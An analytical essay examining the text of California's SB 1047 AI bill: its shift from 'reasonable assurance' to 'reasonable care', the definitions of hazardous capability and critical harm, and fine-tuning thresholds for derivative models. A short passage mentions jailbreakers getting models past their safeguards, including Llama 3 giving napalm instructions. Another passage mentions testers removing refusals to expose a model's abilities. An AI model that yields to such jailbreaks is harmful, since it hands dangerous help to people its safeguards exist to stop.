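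According to Brookings, Caltech researchers who opposed the bill called the required level of confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings says the definition excluding certainty was in print when their letter came out, so the letter dates from between 5 June and 18 August. Its only objection to their claim was that the bill did not require certainty. It agreed that nobody could be certain about every use, because developers find it hard to discover everything a large model can do and the methods for doing so are still immature.

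That is a good answer if the researchers thought the bill required proof of safety. If they meant that developers could not provide even reasonable assurance, their claim was about the science of testing, and the definition does not address it. Academic researchers from seven University of California campuses, USC and Stanford signed a separate statement making this argument. CalChamber quoted them criticising the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". Someone can hold that view without misreading the bill, since poor tests would make it hard to reach any useful level of confidence.

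### Auditors, reactors and medical devices

Auditors, nuclear regulators and medical-device regulators used the phrase "reasonable assurance" before SB 1047, and in each field it means a high standard that falls short of certainty.

An auditor of a public company's accounts must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to investors. Professional standards describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Auditors examine samples and rely on judgement, so a properly conducted audit can miss a skilful fraud. Accountants also offer a cheaper service, called a review, which gives only "limited assurance", the less demanding of the two levels.

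Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor to operate, it must find reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety. That finding takes a long engineering review. But in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. NRC* (1976), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that reasonable assurance required proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The Food and Drug Administration must have reasonable assurance that the riskiest medical devices are safe and effective before it approves them. Under its regulations, reasonable assurance of safety requires valid scientific evidence that the probable health benefits outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show the absence of "unreasonable risk" of illness or injury, which is close to the wording in SB 1047 from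 20 June. Manufacturers often need clinical trials to meet this standard, but the agency can approve a dangerous device if its benefits are large enough.

These examples support a demanding reading of SB 1047, and a critic could fairly have said that the bill borrowed a phrase from reactor licensing. But they do not support the claim that developers had to "prove" or "guarantee" safety, because the standard in all three fields allows that something may still go wrong.

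AI developers might have found the phrase harder to apply than people in these other fields do. Auditors have detailed professional standards, and reactor operators and device makers get a decision from an expert agency before they operate or sell. Under SB 1047, developers would have judged their own models first, and a court might have disagreed years later. The device rules also concentrate on intended use, whereas an AI developer would have had to consider deliberate misuse and modification by strangers. SB 1047 did not say whether a model's benefits could justify some of its risk, although a court might have considered those benefits when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

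### What counts as enough, short of certainty?

Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument in its letter of 2 August. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, quoted the definition and complained that the bill gave no guidance on what reasonable assurance meant, short of certainty. The firm was right that the definition set no minimum. Suppose one developer is 95 percent sure its model poses no unreasonable risk and another is 70 percent sure. Neither is practically certain, and the definition does not help either decide whether it has done enough.

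Because the listed harms were catastrophes, a judge would probably have expected more confidence than for an ordinary product. The term's use in other fields supports the same reading. But this is only a rough guide, and it would not have told a developer whether 95 percent confidence was enough. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed that the Frontier Model Division draft model jury instructions. These might eventually have explained the standard, but they had not yet been written.

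Congress had faced a similar problem in federal securities law, which requires companies to keep accounting controls that provide "reasonable assurances". In 1988 it defined these as the degree of assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". Applying this definition still takes judgement, but companies can consider what a prudent official would do, whereas SB 1047's drafters told developers only what "reasonable assurance" did not mean.

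The firm's August argument was therefore a defensible reading, but it is hard to reconcile with Midha's June claim. A requirement that developers prove nobody could misuse their models would have been impossibly strict but fairly clear. In August the firm quoted the sentence that contradicted Midha's claim and complained, with some justification, that it was too short.

### What reasonable care means

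In August the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. He defined reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and noted that it was already the most common standard in tort law, the law on compensation for injuries.

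Assurance is about how confident someone is in a result, while care is about how they behave. A developer might run every test its competitors run, add several of its own and still be unable to tell whether its model would help somebody build a weapon. It would have had trouble showing reasonable assurance under the July text, but under the August text it could argue that it had behaved as a careful developer would. That argument might still fail, because a careful developer might delay the release.

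Courts have long compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a person is careless for not taking a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose an extra round of testing would reduce the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point. Its expected benefit is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. Skipping the test looks careless if the test costs $1 million, but much less so if it costs $50 million. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and no developer knows the probabilities so exactly, but the example shows why reasonable care does not require every imaginable precaution.

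In the enrolled bill, the California Legislature listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

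All four were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could not win by showing only that its protocol was as good as its competitors', because all of them might be inadequate. Negligence law already worked this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios that could have warned of a storm, even though most tugs did not carry radios.

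Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described the list slightly inaccurately, reporting that the new standard included adherence to safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. None of the four considerations mentions NIST's guidance, and the enrolled bill required developers only to "consider" it, along with other guidance and industry best practice.

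The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the amended bill did not require anyone to "prove" anything. He was right about the standard, since the plaintiff in a civil case normally bears the burden of proof, and the Attorney General would have had to show that a developer had been careless. In practice, though, a developer with poor records would have found it hard to answer the accusation.

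### Was the new standard still murky?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised the bill since its introduction, thought the amendments left "murky compliance standards" in place. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he gave the example of a model providing "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. He argued that people can trick nearly any current model into doing this, depending on what "precise" means, and that only a court could settle the word's meaning.

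Ball was right that the bill did not define "precise instructions", but he left out part of the clause. Instructions counted towards a critical harm only if the resulting attack was catastrophic in scale, and the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Lovely's article names Ball as a good-faith critic, and the omission looks like an honest mistake by someone who had followed the bill closely for months.

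Ball's other objections are stronger. He had thought amendments proposed by the AI company Anthropic would make the safety plan wholly or largely decisive when a court assigned liability, though he acknowledged that others disagreed. In the final text, the plan was one consideration among several. He feared this would be "in essence, strict liability", meaning liability for harm however careful the defendant was. He also complained that the bill did not say what a developer should do when a safeguard would make its model perform worse.

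"Strict liability" is the wrong description of the bill's text, because most of the main safety duties required only reasonable care. The term is more plausible as a prediction of how juries would apply the bill. Jurors who know that a catastrophe has happened tend to judge earlier precautions harshly, and a list of inconclusive considerations would give a developer little protection from hindsight.

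One clause also gives his fear some support. Section 22603(c) prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it did not mention reasonable care. The Attorney General could have argued that a developer broke it whenever such a risk existed, even if the developer had tested carefully and missed the risk. The developer would have answered that a risk is unreasonable only if a careful person would have recognised it and declined to take it. Negligence law supports that answer, but the drafters could have avoided the argument by repeating "reasonable care" in that clause.

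Even so, "reasonable care" was clearer than "reasonable assurance", the term it replaced. A lawyer advising a developer could draw on centuries of court decisions about careful conduct, though few would concern anything like a frontier AI model. The lawyer would have had to interpret "reasonable assurance" by choosing among meanings borrowed from other fields.

### Did a misreading remove the old standard?

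Brookings thought the exaggerated claims "likely played a role" in the August change. It judged that reasonable assurance had probably been the stricter standard, and that replacing it made the bill somewhat less rigorous on safety but more legally certain.

The exaggerated claims probably added to the pressure to replace reasonable assurance with reasonable care, but the evidence does not show that the original standard would have survived without them. The timing is consistent with some influence, because critics had spent the summer telling people that the bill demanded the impossible. Calvin's explanation that not all harms "could be foreseen" also resembles the complaint that Li had published nine days before the sponsors announced the amendments. But Brookings gave no direct evidence of why the drafters made the change, and they had good reasons that did not depend on a misreading.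 The definition of reasonable assurance was incomplete, as Andreessen Horowitz had just pointed out, and every court in the state was familiar with reasonable care. Ball also reported that Wiener had adopted many of Anthropic's proposals, so detailed negotiation with a company that knew the text may have mattered more than public slogans.

The new wording did little to win over two prominent groups of the bill's opponents. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the "additional flexibility and clarity" of the amendments but still saw substantial problems with the bill's underlying design. Eight days later, in R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), another group accepted that supporters had made several amendments in good faith but still asked for a veto, because the bill continued to regulate the development of models.

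## What counted as a "hazardous capability", and could a developer rule one out?

Until 20 June 2024, the confidence that SB 1047 required of developers was mostly about whether a model had a "hazardous capability". A general-purpose model did not have one just because criminals might find it useful. But competent readers could disagree about whether a model had one if it gave a skilled attacker modest help, and the developer of a leading model would have struggled to rule one out before training.

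### The February definition

In the February text, the California Legislature defined a hazardous capability as a covered model's capability "to be used to enable" one of four kinds of harm, provided that the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" if no covered model were available. The harms were:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that resulted in mass casualties;
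- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would break California's Penal Code if a human did them;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

"Capability to be used" refers to what people could do with a model, whatever its developer intended and whether or not anyone had misused it. "Enable" is less clear, because in everyday English it can mean making something possible or just making it easier. The rest of the definition favours the wider meaning, since a harm that is "more difficult" without the model is still possible without it.

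The $500 million threshold always came with another condition. Under the cyberattack clause, the damage had to come from attacks on systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. Under the autonomous-crime clause, the model itself had to commit the acts. Using a chatbot to write better scam emails would satisfy neither clause, however much money the scams brought in. The weapons clause had no dollar figure and depended on "mass casualties", which neither the February text nor the enrolled text defined.

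The autonomous-crime clause had a gap, because many crimes require a state of mind such as intent, and a model may not have one. On 5 June the California Legislature closed it by asking whether the conduct would be a crime if done by a human "with the necessary mental state". The new text also required bodily harm, theft or property damage, and added the word "grave" before "threats" in the catch-all clause.

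### More difficult without which models?

The February text compared a world with covered models to a world without any. This avoided a problem that would arise if two companies released equally dangerous models. If the comparison removed only one model at a time, each company could say that the attacker would have used the other's model, and neither model would count as hazardous.

But comparison with a world that has no covered models made harmless assistance look more important. If covered models speed up most skilled work, they also speed up an attacker's payroll, translation and scheduling, so any of them might seem to make a catastrophe significantly easier.

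Some supporters noticed this in the spring and proposed that the comparison leave safe covered models in place. The 5 June text nearly did so, removing only covered models that did "not qualify for a limited duty exemption". The hypothetical attacker could therefore still use a harmless large model for routine work such as payroll.

The new wording, in print for only fifteen days, was circular if read literally. A model qualified for the exemption only if it had no hazardous capability, but whether it had one now depended on which models qualified. The first covered model that would help someone build a weapon shows the problem. If it qualifies, the comparison assumes the attacker has it either way, so it makes no difference and has no hazardous capability. If it does not qualify, the comparison is with an attacker who lacks it, so its help counts as a hazardous capability. Both answers fit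 the text, but a court would almost certainly have chosen the second, because the first would defeat the bill's purpose.

### Abilities that only experts could bring out

The definition also counted abilities that would appear only after fine-tuning and other modifications by outside experts "intending to demonstrate those abilities". Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still be able to help. Experts can test this by removing the refusals, giving the model tools or training it further. The bill's list of "posttraining modifications" included all of these, so a developer could not use refusals to show that its model lacked a hazardous capability.

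The clause did not limit how much the experts could add. One critic compared the rule to a ban on selling blank books. Experts could take a model that knew no chemistry and train it on weapons manuals. The model would learn what was in the manuals, and its original developer might seem to have produced a hazardous model.

The words "significantly more difficult" partly resolve this objection. Someone who already has the manuals may gain little from a model that repeats them, but a capable model might also explain them and correct the reader's mistakes, which could be a large advantage. The text gave no way to separate abilities that the experts had revealed from those they had added.

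### What the exemption required

To claim the limited duty exemption, a developer had to rule out the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or "may come close to possessing" one, after allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety" and for posttraining modifications.

To meet all these conditions, a developer had to account for improvements others might make to the model, leave a safety margin, and rule out even the possibility that the model could come close to having a hazardous capability.

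The bill provided no way to measure how close a model was to having a hazardous capability. An engineer can design a beam to carry twice its expected load because load has a unit. Suppose testers divide a dangerous task into ten stages and find that novices can complete six with a model's help. A developer could not tell from the bill whether six stages was close to all ten, or whether a reasonable margin was one stage or three.

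The bill also let a developer claim the exemption by comparing its model with another, and the California Legislature kept this provision in the April text. The developer's model qualified if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had the exemption, and if it had no greater general capability. The developer could also compare its model with a smaller one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", but this would seldom help, since a covered model would normally outperform smaller ones.

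The shortcut helped only companies whose models were less capable than the leading developer's, because they could rely on that developer's tests. Even for them, one unexpectedly high benchmark score could block the exemption.

Claiming the exemption before training was even harder, because there was no model to test. Wiener argued for a compute threshold on the grounds that a model's average performance is predictable, but its performance on a single task is less so. The ability to help someone make a particular weapon is closer to a single task than to an average. The good-faith rule protected a developer that guessed wrong and reported its error, but an exemption gave no protection if the developer had unreasonably ignored foreseeable risks.

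### Did the exemption create a catch-22?

CalChamber argued that a developer had to train a model in order to test it, but could not train it until it had established that the exemption applied. The bill therefore "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether", it wrote. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this argument at length in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), their analysis for the 18 June hearing. They endorsed it, writing that it explained why developers were in an impossible position.

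CalChamber was right that developers would find it hard to claim the exemption before training, but the bill did not support CalChamber's conclusion. A developer without the exemption could still train its model if it met the security, shutdown and protocol duties. Those duties applied "until" the model obtained an exemption, and the bill provided for tests after training that could lead to one.

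CalChamber had some support from a separate rule, which barred developers from beginning training if there remained "an unreasonable risk" that someone would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. That rule could have stopped some training runs, but it depended on the remaining risk, not on whether the developer had the exemption. The claim that nobody could train a frontier model was unsupported, and the committee's staff repeated it even though they were defending the bill.

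### Did every model qualify?

On 21 June 2024 the Financial Times published an article about jailbreakers, people who trick AI models into ignoring their safeguards. One of them, known online as Pliny the Prompter, told the newspaper that all AI models would match the bill's description of a hazardous capability. A version of the bill published one day earlier had dropped the term, according to LegiScan's list of versions, so Pliny and the newspaper were probably using the earlier June text.

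His claim does not fit that text either. Only a covered model could have a hazardous capability, and the leading models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. Even without that limit, a jailbreak shows only that a model's safeguards can fail. The article's examples included Meta's Llama 3 giving instructions for napalm, an incendiary weapon whose basic recipe has been public for decades. Such instructions fall well short of enabling mass casualties that would be significantly harder to cause without the model.

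Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm and answered "Possible, but unlikely". Pliny's claim was therefore unsupported, but a short newspaper quotation is no evidence of bad faith. He could fairly have said that no developer should rely on its safeguards when claiming the exemption.

In the spring, the AI researcher Quintin Pope made a more detailed argument, citing FBI figures that put losses from internet crime in 2023 at about $12.5 billion. He argued that if 5 percent of cybercriminals used the best open-weight model, it would be involved in more than $500 million of damage each year ($625 million on his figures), and the bill would effectively ban it even if it made the attacks no worse.

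The last step contradicts the bill's text, because a model that made no difference to the attacks could not make them significantly easier. Most internet crime is also not an attack on critical infrastructure, so Pope would have had to rely on the catch-all clause. If that clause covered any $500 million of damage, the limits in the cyberattack and autonomous-crime clauses would have no purpose, and courts avoid such readings. Pope was right, though, that $500 million is small compared with the economy. Any widely used technology will contribute to that much harm somewhere, so the definition depended heavily on its other words.

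The developer of a model with a hazardous capability lost the exemption and had to put safeguards in place, but the model was not automatically banned. For open-weight models, the safeguard requirement could amount to a ban on publication, because users can remove safeguards from published weights.

Supporters who had read the April text closely also disagreed about how strict it was. Some thought they could already give reasonable assurance that GPT-4 and its rivals lacked hazardous capabilities, as long as testers assumed users would break the safeguards. They accepted that giving that assurance might become impossible as models improved, and thought developers should then change what they released.

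Others also expected the first models above 10^26 operations to be harmless, and so thought many covered models would qualify for the exemption. But they thought the bill's threshold for a hazardous capability was too low. They suggested counting a model as hazardous only if, for example, it could help a small team kill more than a million people, or more than double the pace of a competent hacking team. They also worried that regulators might apply the rule on posttraining modifications too strictly. Neither group thought that every model qualified for the exemption, though the second group's worry about regulators gives some support to critics who expected the bill to restrict harmless models.

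### A model that saves an attacker four weeks

Suppose a skilled team would need twenty weeks to disable a regional power grid and cause $600 million of damage, or sixteen weeks with a covered model's help. The target is critical infrastructure and the damage exceeds $500 million, so under the spring text the model would count as having a hazardous capability if the attack would be "significantly more difficult" without it.

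Two readings are defensible. One competent reader might say no, because the team would succeed anyway and a job that takes a quarter longer needs no more skill. Another might say yes, because weeks of expert labour are an ordinary measure of difficulty and four more weeks would give the authorities more time to detect the attack.

The answer could also depend on the attacker, because the text did not say for whom the harm had to be more difficult without the model. The same model might save experts four weeks and make the attack possible for amateurs who could not have managed it otherwise. Since the definition covered anything people could use a model to do, a cautious developer would have tested the model with both groups.

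Even a developer that was sure a four-week saving did not count as a hazardous capability might not have qualified for the exemption. If fine-tuning could raise the saving to eight weeks, the model might still "come close" to having such a capability.

| Text in print (2024) | How much the model had to help | What decides the four-week case |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 4 June | Harm "significantly more difficult" without any covered model | Whether four weeks is significant |
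| 5 to 19 June | The same, but exempt covered models remain available | Also whether an exempt model would save as much time |
| From 20 June | Harm "caused or enabled" by the model | Whether speeding up an attack enables it, and whether the risk is unreasonable |
| Enrolled text | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by the model | Whether the help is material and includes "precise instructions" or carrying out the attack |

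### From hazardous capability to critical harm

The amendments of 20 June replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm". Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill had previously alternated between the two terms and had defined one by referring readers to the other. Under the new text, a developer had to ask whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, rather than whether the model possessed a dangerous ability.

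The exemption was removed, along with "come close" and the margin for safety. Besides citing CalChamber's catch-22, the staff argued that because the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. Some supporters regretted the change because a company could no longer use the exemption for a model plainly weaker than one already shown to be harmless. They thought this would add costs without improving safety.

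The words "significantly more difficult" were also removed. The staff worried that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could have stabbed people just as easily without it. This was a poor example, since a stabbing spree would be unlikely to cause $500 million of damage, but the staff had found a real mismatch between the phrase's purpose and its wording. According to Wiener and the sponsors, the phrase was meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, but as written it applied to every kind of help.

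The replacement excluded only harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". But a model that writes and runs code for an attacker supplies labour as well as information, and the new text did not say how much that labour had to contribute. On a literal reading, a model that only helped with an attacker's payroll might have "enabled" the attack. The late June text therefore gave more support than the spring one to critics who said the bill could reach any general tool. The main reply was that selling payroll software does not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

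Under the earlier text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. Citing a dictionary, the staff suggested that this arguably required developers only to try their best not to release it. This was another odd reading, since few people would understand a request to refrain from smoking that way. The amendments removed any doubt by replacing "refrain" with an explicit prohibition.

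### Public information and "materially"

The staff admitted that their exclusion for public information was imperfect. They thought it would give AI developers protections similar to Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for much of what their users post. The exclusion also did not account for the possibility that another advanced AI model had produced the online information.

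The California Legislature dealt with the second problem in the enrolled text by requiring that the information be "reasonably publicly accessible" to an ordinary person from somewhere besides a covered model or one of its derivatives. Calvin explained that the exclusion would not protect a model that synthesised obscure virology papers with an expert's skill and so helped someone release a bioweapon, even though the papers were public.

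The new wording settled that extreme case more clearly than ordinary ones. Anyone can borrow an advanced microbiology textbook from a library, but few people can understand it. If "accessible" means that an ordinary person can obtain the information, a model that explains the textbook is repeating accessible information. If it means that an ordinary person can understand and use the information, the explanation may provide something that wasn't already accessible. Calvin's example suggests the second meaning, but the word fits the first at least as well.

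The enrolled text restored a limit on how much help counted by requiring that a model cause a critical harm or "materially" enable it. This excluded trivial help such as payroll or routine emails. Calvin gave the example of a malicious actor who turned a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. If access to the original model did not help, its developer had not materially enabled the harm. The bill also excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to that software's ability to cause them.

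The amendments did not settle the four-week case, because "materially" is as much a matter of degree as "significantly" and the general test no longer stated what to compare the model with. The amended cyberattack clause was more useful, because it required the model to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it. A model that saved the team four weeks by tidying up its ordinary code would probably have fallen outside the clause, while one that did so by writing a detailed attack plan could have fallen within it.

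### Applying the cyberattack clause to a test result

Suppose testers switched off a covered model's safeguards and found that it could break into a simulated company network, unaided and for a few hundred dollars. The February definition counted abilities that appeared only after modification, so testing without safeguards would have fit it, and the low cost would have been relevant to whether such an attack was "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. Under the enrolled text, a model that carried out a real attack itself would have been "conducting" it, so it would not have mattered whether its instructions were precise. But a simulated company network is not critical infrastructure, and breaking into one causes no monetary damage, so the result alone could not show that the model met the rest of the clause.

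## Who was responsible for a model that someone else had changed?

Until June 2024, SB 1047 set no point at which responsibility for changes to a model passed from its original developer to the person who made them, however large the changes were. Supporters came to accept that this was a flaw, and the legislature rewrote the bill's rule on modified models three times.

A hypothetical example shows what the rewrites did. Two firms fine-tune the same base model, which never qualified for the limited duty exemption. Its developer trained it with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs for $150 million, or 75 cents per 10^18 operations. The smaller firm fine-tunes it with 1 × 10^25 FLOPs for $7.5 million, and the larger firm uses 4 × 10^25 FLOPs for $30 million.

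### No limit on changes

In the February text, the California Legislature defined a "derivative model" as one derived from another AI model, including any "modified or unmodified copy" and any combination with other software. The only exception was a model trained "entirely independently". Most duties applied only to covered models that were not derivatives.

Both firms therefore owed little or nothing, and the base model's developer had to plan for what either might do. Before release, it needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from causing a critical harm with a derivative, or from using the model to create a derivative for that purpose. It also had to set "reasonable requirements" for developers of derivatives, presumably through licence terms. These precautions had to allow for changes of any size, but the duty to take them did not make the developer responsible for everything that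 later happened.

A third firm could have trained the model with another 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, more than the original developer had used, and the result would still have been a derivative. Brookings, which defended the bill against its critics, counted this among the bill's "real problems". It wrote that under the 16 May version, a developer could alter someone else's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it.

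The definition also left a way around the bill, because a derivative could come from any AI model, not just a covered one. Suppose a company downloaded a small open-weight model that had taken 10^24 FLOPs to train, then trained it further with 2 × 10^26. Under a literal reading of the definition, the result was a derivative, because nobody had trained it entirely independently. The company would have escaped the main duties, and so would the small model's developer, who had never trained a covered model. A court would probably have resisted that literal reading.

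It was also unclear whether a firm that fine-tuned a model counted as a developer. The February text defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, but excluded end-users and any "application developer using sourced models". A company that fine-tuned a model and sold access to it could have argued that it fit either the definition or the exclusion. This had some practical importance because the February duties to report incidents and re-evaluate safeguards did not exclude derivatives.

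### A quarter of the original compute

The first fix came on 5 June, in a set of changes that Wiener made to address industry groups' concerns, according to MultiState. The California Legislature specified that a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. It also required incident reports and re-evaluation only from developers of nonderivative models.

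In the example, 25 percent of the base model's training compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOPs. The smaller firm used 5 percent and the larger firm 20 percent, so both models remained derivatives and the original developer's responsibilities did not change.

A fine-tuner could apply this rule only if it knew how much computing power the original model had taken to train, which companies often keep secret. The June text therefore required a developer that let others fine-tune its model to give them enough information to tell whether they had passed the threshold.

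The drafters were less careful about models fine-tuned beyond the threshold. Suppose a firm fine-tuned the base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOPs, for $45 million. Its model was no longer a derivative, but it was a covered model only if its training had taken more than 10^26 FLOPs and cost more than $100 million. If the original training counted, the totals were 2.6 × 10^26 FLOPs and $195 million, and the firm owed all of a developer's duties. If only the fine-tuning counted, the model met neither test, and nobody was clearly responsible for it. The first reading is better, because the finished model did need all that computing power and the second reading would have freed the original developer without making anyone else responsible.

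### A fixed threshold, then a price

On 20 June the legislature replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOPs. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least that much computing now created a new covered model, while a copy fine-tuned with that amount or less was a derivative, so a run of exactly that size counted as both. "Developer" now meant a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by enough fine-tuning to create a new one. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the old list of exclusions had created loopholes. For example, a company that bought a computing cluster to train its own model might have claimed the exclusion for clusters.

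On 19 June the larger firm owed no safety duties under the bill. A day later, the same fine-tuning run would have made it a developer, required to write a protocol, run tests and sign a compliance certificate. The two rules set the same threshold for a base model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOPs, since a quarter of that is 3 × 10^25. For larger base models, the fixed number transferred duties to the fine-tuner after less fine-tuning. With a base model of 10^27 FLOPs, it did so at 3 percent of the original compute instead of 25 percent.

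Committee staff oversimplified when they wrote that responsibility "switches over" at the threshold. The original developer's protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to "create another covered model" that was dangerous. If the larger firm's model helped cause a catastrophe, the Attorney General could also have argued that the base model had enabled the harm, since it supplied most of the later model's abilities.

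The same amendments also addressed staff's fear that a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware and claim to be exempt, since the bill counted unmodified copies as derivatives. Staff probably overstated the danger, because the duties before training applied before there was a model to copy, and the release safeguards already mentioned derivatives. The new wording settled the question by making developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

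In August the legislature added a cost floor, so that fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOPs and cost more than $10 million. Calvin described this floor as permanent protection for the open-source ecosystem, since no agency could change it. It made no difference to either firm in the example, because at 75 cents per 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 FLOPs cost $22.5 million. The floor would have mattered only if the price of compute fell below about 33 cents per 10^18 operations, or if the state lowered the compute threshold after 2027.

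Calvin also said that each person would count only their own fine-tuning, because an open-source model might already have had an unknown amount. If four unconnected firms in turn each added 1 × 10^25 FLOPs, the final model would have had as much fine-tuning as the larger firm's, but none of the four would have been a developer. Calvin expected the common law to stop people from deliberately splitting up a run. If the firms had not coordinated, only the original developer would have had duties.

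| Text in print (2024) | Smaller firm: 1 × 10^25 FLOPs, $7.5 million | Larger firm: 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 4 June | Derivative; the original developer has the main duties | Derivative; the original developer has the main duties |
| 5 to 19 June | Derivative, at 5 percent of the original compute; the firm owes no safety duties | Derivative, at 20 percent; the firm owes no safety duties |
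| 20 June to 18 August | Derivative; the firm owes no safety duties | New covered model; the firm owes a developer's duties |
| Enrolled text | The firm owes no safety duties; a drafting error leaves the model's status unclear | New covered model; the firm owes a developer's duties |

Even where the larger firm was clearly a developer, its maximum penalty was uncertain. The enrolled bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power "used to train the covered model". The firm's cap would be $3 million if only the fine-tuning counted, and $18 million if the original training counted too.

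### "Regardless of training costs"

Wiener told Andreessen Horowitz in July that the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. The firm replied on 2 August that this was incorrect and that "the bill applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs".

The firm was literally right about the text then in print, because the fine-tuning clause set a minimum number of computing operations but no minimum cost. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in its summary of the same version, also distinguished derivatives from other fine-tuned models by computing power alone.

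But anyone who read only that sentence might have pictured a startup spending a few thousand dollars, which the compute threshold ruled out. At the prices in the example, the cheapest fine-tuning run that created any duties cost $22.5 million. The firm had a better argument about the future, because from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold, and no price floor prevented it from covering much cheaper projects. Here too the firm exaggerated, writing that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the process. The June amendments set loose limits, requiring the Division to reflect the scientific literature and widely accepted standards and to target the models that posed the greatest risk.

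Brookings treated the sentence about training costs as a misrepresentation that came from "misconstruing the bill's definition of 'developer'". That criticism does not fit, because the sentence was about which models the bill covered, and the clause defining those models then had no price in it. The legislature had added one by the time Brookings published in September.

The firm made a clearer mistake a few lines later. It wrote that at least three models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, according to estimates, GPT-4. It predicted that the number of covered models would probably at least triple within a year. But its figures were for entire training runs, and the threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. No model was covered yet, because the leading ones had used well under 10^26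 FLOPs, so the correct count was zero.

### Was everyone who modified a model covered?

The letter also said that, "practically speaking", anyone with access to a covered model who "modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. This claim had some basis in the bill, which counted copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning" as derivatives and set no minimum compute or cost for them. A programmer who connected a covered model to a search engine would have made a derivative.

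However, making a derivative created no duties. The safety duties fell on developers, defined since June as people who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one enough to create a new one. The programmer had done neither. The firm quoted the definitions of covered models and derivatives in this passage but not the definition of a developer, which would have answered its point.

As the firm pointed out elsewhere in the letter, startups that relied on a covered model would have felt the bill's effects if a court had ordered the original developer to shut it down. That milder claim is defensible, but relying on a regulated developer would not have made the startups subject to the regulation themselves. The text of 2 August did not support the firm's stronger claim. The spring text came somewhat closer because it defined a developer broadly, though even then most duties excluded derivatives.

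The mistake was also easy to make because lawyers often described the bill in terms of models instead of people. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that SB 1047 "regulates" both covered models and their derivatives, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm, said it would create "obligations related to" derivatives. Both descriptions are accurate, but a hurried reader could take either to mean that the obligations fell on whoever made the derivative. Davis Wright Tremaine avoided the problem by then quoting the definition of a developer.

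### Were only models above $100 million covered?

Supporters' most common reassurance about the bill's scope needs to be tested in the same way. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train". On the next page, they listed fine-tuning as another way for a model to be covered, without giving a cost threshold. Wiener also used the word "only" in his July letter. On 19 July, the law firm Orrick (2024) gave a similar impression when it said the obligations would fall on those training "the most powerful and well-funded" models.

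Wiener's statement was true if read as a claim about models, because a covered fine-tuned model always contained a base model that had cost more than $100 million. The larger firm's model, for example, took $180 million of computing power in all. But he was answering a complaint about startups, and a startup would naturally read the statement as being about its own spending. Andreessen Horowitz was right to object, because under the text in print from 20 June, a company could have become a developer by spending $22.5 million.

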